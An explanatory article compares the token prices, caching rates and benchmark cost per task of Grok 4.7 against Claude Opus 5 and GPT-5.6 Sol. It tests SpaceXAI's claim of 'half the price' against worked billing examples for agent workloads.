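# Grok 4.7: price and speed compared with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

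## The launch of Grok 4.7 and the claims about its price and speed

Grok 4.7 is a large language model for coding and office work, released on 21 September 2026 by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Customers pay $2 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) they send to it and $6 for every million it generates, the same as for its predecessor, Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as twice as fast as comparable models at half their price. Its closest rivals in ability, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both cost more per token. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, which varies widely between models. A model that generates text quickly can still take a long time to finish a task if it generates a lot of text.

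### The three models

SpaceXAI was formed when Musk folded an earlier AI company, xAI, into the rocket maker SpaceX. Musk also agreed to buy Cursor, a fast-growing AI coding platform, for $60 billion, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). SpaceXAI then released three Grok models within eleven weeks: Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), weighted toward problems that take many hours. It calls Grok 4.7 the company's most capable model for coding and knowledge work.

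Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rank below a more expensive model from the same company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that month that Opus had been Anthropic's top family until shortly before. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked above it and cost twice as much per token. GPT-5.6 Sol also dates from July 2026. It is the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models, above Terra and Luna, in the price table that Willison (2026) drew up the day after Grok 4.7's launch in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna...*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol.

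Musk aimed Grok 4.7 at this second tier. Pillai's *Cheap Intelligence* quotes a post in which he expected it to be "roughly on par with Opus 5.0" and thought a future Grok 4.9 would probably reach the class of Astra and Fable. The comparison with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was current for only a day, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September.

### Tokens, reasoning effort and agents

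Providers charge separate rates for the tokens a model receives (input) and the tokens it generates (output). The two rates are usually written side by side in dollars per million tokens, so Grok 4.7's price is $2/$6. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens therefore costs 2 cents for input and 0.6 cents for output.

Current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and customers pay for that text as output, though they may never see it in full. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this text a model generates. The levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though not every model offers all of them. The setting can matter more than the choice of model. When Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests language models independently of their makers, ran Claude Opus 5.5 through a broad set of tests, the average task cost $0.98 at low effort and $10.04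 at max, and the model's score rose from 35 to 58. Comparisons between models therefore depend on the settings used. SpaceXAI's launch table compared Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high and GPT-5.6 Sol at max.

Bills grow fastest when a model works as an agent, running programs, opening files and checking the results over many turns. The model keeps no memory between turns, so each new turn has to include the record of the work so far. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the model receives 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second and 50,000 on the fiftieth, for a total of 1,275,000 tokens of input. After 100 turns the total is 5,050,000, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input. Real agents behave much like this. On a set of long office projects in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.6 took about half as many turns as Opus 5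 at max effort and used about a quarter as many input tokens.

Providers reduce this cost by storing text they have already processed and billing it as cached input, at a lower rate, when the customer sends it again. Grok 4.7's cached rate is a quarter of its normal input rate. In the 50-turn example, caching would cut the input bill from $2.55 to about $0.71 if every repeated token qualified. The discount varies between providers, so two models with the same input price can produce quite different bills for long tasks.

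An agent also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Grok 4.7 runs in Cursor, in SpaceXAI's Grok Build and in harnesses from other companies. A harness can limit the number of turns and shape what the model receives at each one, so it affects both cost and score. This is one reason published results for the same model on the same test can differ. SpaceXAI listed 57.9% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks at a computer's command line, while Artificial Analysis measured 52.0%. The harness may explain part of that gap, but the two runs could have differed in other ways.

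### The claims and their baselines

Reports of the launch differed in how clearly they identified the models that Grok 4.7 was cheaper than. *Grok4.7模型正式发布* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial news site Caijing, repeated the company's claim of twice the speed and half the price of comparable models, without naming any. Grok 4.7 cost the same as Grok 4.6, so the claim did not describe a price cut from the previous version. In the Indian magazine *Open*, Pillai named the rivals, placing Grok 4.7 within reach of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but clearly below Fable and Astra. Pillai thought Grok 4.7 could compete only because of its lower price, since most users do not need the best model available.

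SpaceXAI made two claims about price and speed in its announcement of Grok 4.7. Directly under the title, the company wrote "Twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models." A few lines later, it wrote that Grok 4.7 is "Served at the same price and speed as Grok 4.6". The claims are compatible because the first compares Grok 4.7 with other companies' models and the second compares it with its predecessor. If Grok 4.6 was already twice as fast as its rivals at half the price, Grok 4.7 would keep that advantage without changing either.

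SpaceXAI said it had improved the quality of the work in Grok 4.7. The advertised advantage in price and speed was not new to this model. If Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.6 do run at the same speed, the claim of double speed must also hold for Grok 4.6, so measurements of the older model are relevant evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Grok 4.6 generates text slightly more slowly than Sol when both run at their highest-scoring settings. SpaceXAI did not specify whether "fast" referred to the rate of text generation, the wait before an answer begins, or the time a whole task takes.

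In the announcement, SpaceXAI also offers "a fast variant with twice the output speed at twice the price". Both figures are relative to the standard Grok 4.7, which is the model priced at $2/$6. Taken at face value, this claim and the earlier one together imply that the fast variant costs about as much as the comparable models and runs at four times their speed.

It is unclear which models count as comparable. SpaceXAI's price table includes two outside models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1, and a chart of coding results adds Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Of the two with listed prices, Sol fits the claim better, because Grok 4.7's input rate is exactly half of Sol's and its output rate is less than half. Fable 5.1 costs so much more that "half" would be a strange way to describe the difference.

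The claim of half the price had also been made before, but on a different basis. When SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July, it said the model could match its peers at about half the cost because it had "twice greater token efficiency", meaning that it used fewer tokens per job (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Musk made a similar claim at the time, calling Grok 4.5 "faster, more token-efficient and lower cost" than Opus-class models in the post that Axios quoted. The September slogan refers to price but not token efficiency. A model at half the price per token still costs as much per job if it uses twice as many tokens.

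SpaceXAI did offer some evidence on the cost of whole jobs. It charted scores on CursorBench 4.0 against average cost per task, and on that basis placed Grok 4.7 "at the frontier in price-performance". But CursorBench covers only coding, and it comes from Cursor, the company that Musk had agreed to buy. A broader test by someone without a stake in the result is better evidence.

### The Intelligence Index and its versions

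The most useful source of that kind is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score for language models. Artificial Analysis runs each model through nine or ten tests, gives each test a fixed weight and adds up the results. The tests cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge, almost entirely in English. The company also publishes a cost per task, which is the average bill for one task in the Index, with the same weighting, whether or not the model succeeds. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the company calculates this cost using the token counts each provider reports and live measurements of how much input typically qualifies for the cached rate. The cost per task therefore reflects token price, token use and caching.

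The contents of the Index keep changing, and four main versions have been in use since the summer of 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the leading models all scored near the top and the test no longer separated them. The company has also given more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily prepare their models for.

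| Version | In use | Tests | Weight on private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 4.1.1 | June to early September 2026 | GDPval-AA v2 (professional work), 𝜏³-Banking (customer service), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge and invented answers), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), GPQA Diamond (science questions), CritPt (research physics) | 20% |
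| 4.2 | From 4 September 2026 | As 4.1, without GPQA Diamond and with AA-Briefcase (long office projects) and GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 40% |
| 4.3 to 4.3.2 | September and October 2026 | As 4.2, with Terminal-Bench 4.0 in place of 2.1 and AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business software) in place of 𝜏³-Banking | 45% |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | Since 27 October 2026 | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects), Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks), a hard subset of CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1, HLE-Diamond (a refined Humanity's Last Exam) | 60% |

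Grok 4.7 came out during the 4.3 series, which uses harder tests than the 4.1 series. In August, under the 4.1 series, its predecessor, Grok 4.6, scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Opus 5. Under version 4.3, Grok 4.6 scored 44, Sol 47 and Opus 5 51. All three scores fell, but by different amounts, and Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 grew from two points to seven. No conversion factor can turn an August score into a September one, because the tests measure somewhat different abilities. Scores can also rise with a new version, as GPT-6 Astra's did from 53 under version 4.3 to 57 under version 5.

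The cost per task also changes between versions. Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 per task in August and $1.86 under version 4.3 at high effort. SpaceXAI had not changed its rates for input, cached input or output, but the newer tasks take more work. Astra's cost rose from $3.26 to $6.24 between versions 4.3 and 5.

Under version 4.3, GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort cost $1.99 per task, and Grok 4.6's cost differed by 13 cents. Comparing the $1.99 with Grok 4.6's August figure of $0.84, which came from a different version, would wrongly suggest that Grok does the same work for less than half the money.

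## Token prices of the three models

When SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7, its rates for new input and output were at most half those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Its rate for cached input, however, was the same as Opus 5's and higher than Sol's. Agents reread so much cached text that this rate determines whether Grok costs half as much as the other two models or about two-thirds as much.

### Rates on launch day

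These were the standard rates on 21 September 2026, in dollars per million tokens, for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Cache writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | $2 | $0.50 | No separate charge listed | $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $0.40 | $5 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $6.25 (stored for 5 minutes) or $10 (1 hour) | $25 |

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list in force since 31 August, gives all the Opus 5 rates. Anthropic has kept $5/$25 for every Opus model from 4.5 to 5, as Willison pointed out. The Sol rates are on OpenAI's model page, *GPT-5.6 Sol*. For Grok, Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), citing the developer release notes, reports that cached input also costs the same as on Grok 4.6. xAI's documentation page for Grok 4.6, *grok-4.6*, lists prices for input, cached input and output but not for cache writes.

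When the provider first stores a piece of text, which is called a cache write, the customer pays the write rate instead of the normal input rate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) attributes the extra charge to the memory that stored text takes up, whether or not anyone uses it again. Anthropic already had such a charge, and OpenAI introduced its first with the GPT-5.6 models.

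On Sol, writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the input rate, and rereading it costs a tenth of the input rate. Sending the same text twice therefore costs 1.35 times the input rate with caching and twice the rate without, so caching saves money from the first reuse. The same is true of five-minute storage on Opus 5, but one-hour storage costs twice the input rate and saves money only from the second reuse.

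Cached input costs 90% less than regular input on Sol and Opus 5, and 75% less on Grok 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1's input rate is five times Grok 4.7's, but its cached rate of $0.25 is half of Grok 4.7's. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* lists SpaceXAI's earlier model, Grok 4.5, at the same $2/$6 as Grok 4.7 but with a lower cached rate of $0.30.

### Sol's price since July

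OpenAI launched Sol on 9 July at $5 for input, $30 for output and $0.50 for cached input. Three weeks later it cut the prices of the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, but not Sol's, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). On 21 August, Sol's price fell to $4 for input, $20 for output and $0.40 for cached input. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists the cut as 20% for input and 33.3% for output.

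Sol's price cut came nine days after Grok 4.6 launched. Grok 4.6 launched at 40% of Sol's input rate and 20% of its output rate. Grok 4.7 kept the same price as Grok 4.6, but after the cut this was 50% of Sol's input rate and 30% of its output rate. *GPT-5.6 Sol is now 50% off a lower price* (Zheng, 2026) describes a half-price offer on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that resells access to models. The offer lowered Sol's price to $2 for input, the same as Grok's, and $10 for output. It ran through 18 September, three days before Grok 4.7 came out.

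OpenAI called the August price promotional and guaranteed it "at least through November 21, 2026". Willison described this as a scheduled 25% increase for November, which fits the input rate, since it would go from $4 back to $5. A full return to the July prices would raise the output rate by 50%, from $20 to $30. However, OpenAI guaranteed the discount for a minimum period and did not commit to any increase. After VeitB (2026) posted the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum as *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, another user expected the old price to return but noted that OpenAI had left room to extend the discount.

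The 25% rise had not taken effect by mid-November. At the end of October, OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers still listed Sol at $4/$20. overfeed.news' *OpenAI raises prices for GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss-20b on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that the price on OpenRouter, another reseller, rose on 16 November by only 10%, to $4.40/$22. The related GPT-5.6 Sol Pro stayed at $4/$20 there, which makes a general increase by OpenAI less likely. OpenAI adds exactly 10% for processing in a chosen region, so OpenRouter may have switched to a regional service, but nobody has confirmed this, or whether OpenAI restored the July rates after the guaranteed period ended on 21 November.

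### The bill for two mixes of tokens

To turn these rates into a bill, multiply the number of tokens of each type by its rate and add the results:

cost = (new input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

If a provider charges for cache writes, it bills any new input it caches at the write rate. OpenAI gives the basic formula on its rate card and charges the same rates at every level of reasoning effort.

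A blended token price depends heavily on the mix of cached input, new input and output. Artificial Analysis publishes a blended price per million tokens that assumes a ratio of 7:2:1. This price is $3.08 for Sol, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* lists $3.85 for Opus 5. The same calculation for Grok 4.7 gives $1.35.

In long agent conversations, Willison wrote, more than 90% of input tokens are billed at the cached rate, and there is much less output than input. The lower half of the table gives the price of a job with one million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 17,500 output tokens. Both halves exclude cache-write charges.

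| Tokens | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blended mix** | | | |
| 700,000 cached input | $0.35 | $0.28 | $0.35 |
| 200,000 new input | $0.40 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| 100,000 output | $0.60 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Total | $1.35 | $3.08 | $3.85 |
| **Agent's mix** | | | |
| 900,000 cached input | $0.45 | $0.36 | $0.45 |
| 100,000 new input | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| 17,500 output | $0.11 | $0.35 | $0.44 |
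| Total | $0.76 | $1.11 | $1.39 |

Grok costs 44% as much as Sol and 35% as much as Opus 5 on the blended mix, but 68% and 54% as much on the agent's mix. Most of the saving on the blended mix comes from output, where Grok's price is furthest below its rivals'. The saving is smaller on the agent's mix because that mix has little output and a lot of cached input, which costs more on Grok than on Sol. If SpaceXAI took 90% off for cached text, as its rivals do, the agent's job would cost about $0.49 on Grok, or 44% of Sol's bill, the same share as on the blended mix.

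Input costs less on Grok than on Sol until the cached share reaches about 95%. In the earlier example of a 50-turn agent, 96% of the input qualified for the cached rate, and the input cost $0.71 on Grok. On Sol it would cost $0.69 before write charges and $0.74 with them. Grok's total bill would still be smaller because of its lower output rate, unless the agent generated very little text.

Charges for cache writes favour Grok. If the agent stores all 100,000 new tokens, the job costs $1.21 on Sol. On Opus 5 it costs $1.51 with five-minute storage and $1.89 with one-hour storage. The job costs $0.76 on Grok, which is 62% of the cost on Sol and half or less of the cost on Opus 5. OpenAI does not charge enterprise users for cache writes in Codex, its coding tool.

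### Long prompts, fast modes and regional processing

Grok's rates double when a prompt passes 200,000 tokens, to $4 for input, $1 for cached input and $12 for output. The higher rates apply to the whole request, including the first 200,000 tokens, according to a July change in the developer documentation recorded by Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). A prompt of 199,000 uncached tokens therefore costs about $0.40, while one of 201,000 costs about $0.80.

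Short questions never come near this limit, but a large codebase can exceed it in one request. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record on every turn reaches it after 200 turns, and each turn after that costs double. Its harness can prevent this by condensing the older parts of the record. Grok 4.7 accepts up to 500,000 tokens at once, so the surcharge applies to the upper three-fifths of that range.

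Sol has a higher threshold of 272,000 tokens. Above it, OpenAI doubles the rates for input and cached input to $8 and $0.80, and raises the output rate by half to $30. These rates also apply to the full request. Anthropic's rates for Opus 5 stay the same at any request length up to the model's limit of one million tokens. The next table applies these terms to the agent's mix, assuming that its million input tokens are split across several requests of the given length. It again leaves out cache writes.

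| Length of each prompt | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200,000 tokens | $0.76 | $1.11 | $1.39 |
| 200,000 to 272,000 tokens | $1.51 | $1.11 | $1.39 |
| Over 272,000 tokens | $1.51 | $2.05 | $1.39 |

Between the two thresholds, Grok is the most expensive of the three. Above 272,000 tokens, it is cheaper than Sol again, but Opus 5 is the cheapest despite having the highest basic rates. Five-minute cache writes would erase Opus 5's advantage over Grok by raising its bill to $1.51, the same as Grok's. OpenAI does not apply Sol's long-prompt surcharge in Codex when the user signs in with a ChatGPT account, which matters for coding, where long prompts are common.

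Prompt length affects the price less when output makes up more of the tokens. On the blended mix, Grok costs $2.70 per million tokens at its long-prompt rates. That is only 12% less than Sol at its normal rates ($3.08), and Opus 5 costs $3.85.

All three companies also sell faster service at twice the standard price:

| Model | Fast price | Advertised or reported speed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
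| Grok 4.7 | $4/$12 | 2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $8/$40 | Up to 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $10/$50 | About 2.5 times |

Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* gives the price of the fast version of Opus 5, and DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives its speed. According to Digital Matters, SpaceXAI offers Grok's fast variant only in Cursor and Grok Build, so developers cannot call it from their own software through the public interface. The price table in Franzen's *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* (2026) lists the $4/$12 price in Cursor for prompts of up to 256,000 tokens.

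Every provider charges double for its fast version, so Grok keeps its usual price advantage among the fast versions. Fast Grok does less well against its rivals' standard versions. Its input rate equals standard Sol's and its output rate is 60% of Sol's, but its cached rate, also doubled, is $1 compared with Sol's $0.40. The agent's job costs $1.51 on fast Grok, 36% more than on standard Sol and slightly more than on standard Opus 5.

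Grok's rates are 10% higher if processing stays in the United States. This does not affect the comparison, because Anthropic adds 10% for the same service and OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing of recent models.

Customers who can wait may pay less for Opus 5 and Sol. Anthropic halves Opus 5's rates for batch processing, in which it handles a large set of requests together, and OpenAI offers Sol at $2/$10 on its slower Flex service. New input costs the same with Sol on Flex as with standard Grok.

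### Where "half the price" holds

If Grok and Sol use the same number of each type of token, whether the claim of half the price holds depends on the ratio of output to cached tokens. Grok's price for new input is exactly half of Sol's. Its output price is $4 per million tokens below half of Sol's, and its cached input price is $0.30 per million above half. Grok therefore costs at most half as much as Sol when a job produces at least 75 output tokens for every 1,000 cached tokens it reads.

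Grok costs less than half as much as Sol on the blended mix, which has 143 output tokens per 1,000 cached tokens, but more than half as much on the agent's mix, which has 19. With 90% of the input cached, an agent would have to generate 67,500 output tokens per million input tokens (75 per 1,000 cached), nearly four times as many as in the example, for Grok's price to fall to half of Sol's.

Grok can more easily reach half the cost of Opus 5, because its price for new input is also less than half of Opus 5's. For Grok to cost half as much, the same agent would need to produce about 27,000 output tokens per million input tokens, or fewer if cache writes are counted. In the example, counting five-minute cache writes is just enough to bring Grok's cost down to half of Opus 5's.

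Single requests with fresh text meet the condition against both rivals. The earlier example of 10,000 input and 1,000 output tokens costs 2.6 cents on Grok, 6 cents on Sol and 7.5 cents on Opus 5. Long agent jobs, which SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 to do, generally don't meet it against Sol at its promotional price. At Sol's July rates, before OpenAI's August cut, the agent's job would cost about $1.48, and Grok's $0.76 would be 51% of that. The slogan would have fit agent jobs much better at those rates, and it would again if they returned.

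## Why a task costs more on Grok 4.7 than on Grok 4.6

Grok 4.7 has the same token prices as Grok 4.6 but usually takes more turns and tokens to finish a task. In September, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of about $3.74 per Intelligence Index task for Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort and $1.86 for Grok 4.6 at high. Grok 4.7 can cost less than Grok 4.6 when it runs at a lower effort setting. In November, Grok 4.7 at low effort matched the score of Grok 4.6 at xhigh for 38% less.

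### The launch measurements

The September figures, which Digital Matters took from version 4.3.2 of the Index, compare the two models at different effort levels, so the doubling in cost reflects a higher setting as well as a newer model. With both models at high, Grok 4.7 cost roughly $2.73 per task, about 47% more than Grok 4.6. Moving Grok 4.7 from high to xhigh added another 37%. High is the default, so customers who switched from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 without changing the settings could expect an increase closer to 47%.

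The extra text Grok 4.7 generates accounts for only about a seventh of the $1.88 increase in cost per task, although Digital Matters attributes the increase to it. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) cites Artificial Analysis' counts of about 81,000 output tokens per task for Grok 4.7 at xhigh and 36,000 for Grok 4.6 at high. At $6 per million tokens, this output costs $0.49 on Grok 4.7 and $0.22 on Grok 4.6, a difference of $0.27. Even if every request had passed the 200,000-token threshold, where the output rate doubles, output would account for less than 30% of the increase.

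The rest of the increase must come from input. If output was billed at the standard rate, input cost about $3.25 per task on Grok 4.7 and $1.64 on Grok 4.6, so it roughly doubled too.

Input also made up most of the cost of a later run of Grok 4.6 at xhigh. According to Artificial Analysis, the model received 4.55 billion input tokens and generated 79.9 million output tokens, a ratio of 57 to 1. At standard rates, the output cost about $480. The input would have cost at least $2,275 even if all of it had qualified for the cached rate, so input accounted for at least 83% of the total. In August, Artificial Analysis described the output price as the main cost in work that needs a lot of reasoning. That can be true when a model answers a hard question in one turn, but the Index now consists largely of agent tasks.

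### How extra turns raise the bill

An agent's input on each turn includes the whole record of the job so far, so every extra turn adds to the cost. If the harness also keeps the model's reasoning in the record, the customer pays for that reasoning once as output and again as input on each later turn.

Suppose an agent opens a 10,000-token file once, on turn 10 of a job. The file costs 2 cents on the turn the model first receives it and half a cent on every later turn, at the cached rate. In total, the file costs 22 cents if the job takes 50 turns and 32 cents if it takes 70.

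The whole record behaves like this file. If an agent takes *n* turns and adds *k* tokens to the record on each, its input bill on either Grok model is:

input bill = *k* × [2*n* + 0.5 × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2] ÷ 1,000,000

The first term in the brackets covers each token's first appearance, at $2 per million. The second covers the repeats, at $0.50 per million, and grows with the square of the number of turns. The table extends the earlier example of a 50-turn agent and assumes that every repeated token qualifies for the cached rate.

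| Job | New input | Cached input | Input bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 turns, 1,000 tokens added per turn | 50,000 | 1,225,000 | $0.71 |
| 70 turns, 1,000 tokens added per turn | 70,000 | 2,415,000 | $1.35 |
| 70 turns, 1,250 tokens added per turn | 87,500 | 3,018,750 | $1.68 |

Even if prices stay the same, taking 40% more turns raises the input bill by 89%. If each turn also adds 25% more text, the input bill more than doubles.

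Results from CursorBench 4.0, Cursor's coding test, fit this pattern. Cursor publishes the average cost per task and the average number of steps, which roughly correspond to turns. At medium effort, Grok 4.7 took 1.5 times as many steps as at low effort and cost 2.2 times as much. At xhigh, it took 2.2 times as many steps as at low effort and cost 3.8 times as much. Cost rose faster than the number of steps, though at xhigh it rose less than the square of the number of steps.

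Steps and cost per task show a similar jump between versions of the test. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7* reports an average of 110 steps and $10.19 per task for Grok 4.7 at xhigh on CursorBench 4.1. The averages on version 4.0 were 88 steps and $6.01, so a task on the newer test took 25% more steps and cost 70% more. The two versions may contain different tasks, which could account for some of the difference.

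### What SpaceXAI changed

The larger base model, one of the changes SpaceXAI named, does not by itself raise the customer's bill. All else equal, it needs more computation for each token, but SpaceXAI bears that expense as long as the token price stays the same.

The longer training is a more likely cause. Reinforcement learning on very long problems rewards a model for continuing until it has solved them, and a model trained this way may also work longer on ordinary tasks. Cursor, which trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, says the model "keeps moving toward a finished result". The measured increases in steps and output are consistent with this explanation, but neither company has published a breakdown of the extra tokens, so the link between the training and the higher cost is an inference.

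SpaceXAI also says that Grok 4.7 checks its own work more carefully. Checking is expensive because much of it happens late, when the record is close to its full length. To check a piece of code, an agent may run the tests, read the errors, reopen the file and make a correction, and each step can take a turn. In the 70-turn example with 1,000 tokens per turn, the last 20 turns cost $0.64, almost as much as the first 50. These turns may be worth paying for if they catch mistakes, but customers also pay for them when the work was already correct.

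Long jobs are also more likely to reach Grok's doubled rates for long prompts. Replacing older parts of the record with a summary can prevent this and make each later turn cheaper. But the customer pays for the summary, and Cross warns that a detail left out of it can matter many steps later.

The cost of a task also rose with the previous release. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured $0.31 per task for Grok 4.5 in July and $0.84 for Grok 4.6 in August. Both results come from the 4.1 series of the Index, and both models cost $2/$6. SpaceXAI had raised the cached rate from $0.30 to $0.50, but even if the whole bill had been for cached input, that would have raised the cost to only about $0.52. The remaining $0.32 or more must come from heavier token use or less effective caching.

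### A coding test with a different result

On CursorBench 4.0, however, Grok 4.7 cost about as much as Grok 4.6, or less, at every matching effort level.

| Effort | Model | Score | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Grok 4.6 | 33.4% | $2.25 | 16,307 | 32 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 33.1% | $1.58 | 15,677 | 40 |
| Medium | Grok 4.6 | 36.1% | $3.48 | 24,893 | 40 |
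| | Grok 4.7 | 41.6% | $3.49 | 36,683 | 60 |
| High | Grok 4.6 | 40.4% | $5.20 | 41,387 | 48 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 43.9% | $4.69 | 56,382 | 71 |
| Xhigh | Grok 4.6 | 41.4% | $6.10 | 49,814 | 56 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 46.3% | $6.01 | 70,141 | 88 |

The token counts must leave out most of the input, and they probably cover output alone. Even at Grok's highest output rate, 70,141 tokens would cost $0.84, far less than the $6.01 that Cursor calculated.

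At high effort, Grok 4.7 took 48% more steps than Grok 4.6 and used 36% more tokens, yet cost 10% less. If the listed tokens are output tokens, the rest of the cost was about 6 cents per step on Grok 4.7 and 10 cents on Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 may have kept a shorter context, had more of it billed at the cached rate, or passed the 200,000-token threshold less often. SpaceXAI says the model manages long context better, but the reason can't be determined from Cursor's figures because they don't separate new input from cached input.

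The savings may also depend on the harness, so they may not apply to other harnesses or to non-coding work. The 47% increase reported by Artificial Analysis is the better guide to the cost of general work at the default setting.

Cross also considers the cost of failed attempts. Grok 4.7 scored 19.6% on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work, from which Cross concludes that a customer would need about five runs for each success. By the same reasoning, Grok 4.6, which scored 15.8%, would need more than six. The calculation assumes that each new run has the same chance of success, but a model that fails a task once may keep failing it. It also uses the Intelligence Index average of 81,000 output tokens, and legal tasks may use more or fewer.

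CursorBench gives both cost and score for the same tasks. If its scores are success rates, each success at high effort cost about $10.70 on Grok 4.7 and $12.90 on Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's launch table uses xhigh effort for Grok 4.7 and high for Grok 4.6, and at those settings the cost per success was nearly the same, at about $13 and $12.90.

### Lower effort on the newer model

By November, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5.0.2 of the Index, whose tasks cost more to run. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* lists these results:

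| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Cost compared with Grok 4.6 at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 35 | $7.77 | 66% more |
| Grok 4.7, high | 35 | $6.18 | 32% more |
| Grok 4.7, low | 31 | $2.92 | 38% less |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 31 | $4.68 | – |

At xhigh, Grok 4.7 cost $3.09 more per task than Grok 4.6 and scored four points higher. Grok 4.6 has no November result at high, so the 47% difference from September cannot be checked against the newer tasks.

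Grok 4.7 costs more per task than Grok 4.6 when both run at xhigh. But at low effort, it matched Grok 4.6's xhigh score of 31 on the Index for $2.92 per task instead of $4.68. Low effort is therefore the better comparison for a customer who was satisfied with Grok 4.6 at xhigh.

On this test, Grok 4.7 gains less from extra effort at higher settings. Going from low to high raises the score by four points and more than doubles the cost per task, adding $3.26. Going from high to xhigh adds another $1.59 without changing the score, though the scores are rounded and could hide a small gain. On CursorBench 4.0, the same step raised the score by 2.4 points and the cost by 28%, so xhigh may still be worth using for difficult code.

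On CursorBench, however, Grok 4.7 at low effort scored 8.3 points below Grok 4.6 at xhigh, so it is not a safe substitute for coding. Grok 4.7 needed medium effort to match Grok 4.6 at xhigh (41.6% against 41.4%), and at that setting it cost $3.49 per task instead of $6.10, about 43% less.

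## Cost per task against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

On the Intelligence Index, with each model at its highest effort setting, Grok 4.7 cost about a third less per task than Opus 5 but nearly twice as much as Sol. On CursorBench 4.0, Cursor's coding test, it cost half as much per task as Opus 5 and 27% less than Sol.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates the cost

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June as a simple average: the total cost of running a model through the Index, divided by the number of tasks. The current definition, in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, adds weights. For each test, the company multiplies the number of tokens of each type by their price, adds up the results and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages across the tests, using the same weights as for the Index score:

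cost per task = sum over all tests of (weight × cost of running the test ÷ number of tasks in the test)

Artificial Analysis prices new input, cached input, cache write, reasoning and answer tokens separately. It uses either the developer's list price or the median price across the companies that sell the model, so it excludes discounts for batch processing and subscriptions.

The weights have a large effect on the cost per task because the tests differ so much in size. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights AA-Briefcase, which has 91 long office projects, and AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 factual questions, at 15% each. If a model cost $20 per project and 2 cents per question, a simple average over all 3,091 tasks would be 61 cents, but weighting the two tests equally would give $10.01. Agent tests carry 60% of the weight in version 5, and an agent can take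 up to 500 turns on one Briefcase project, so the cost per task mostly reflects long agent jobs.

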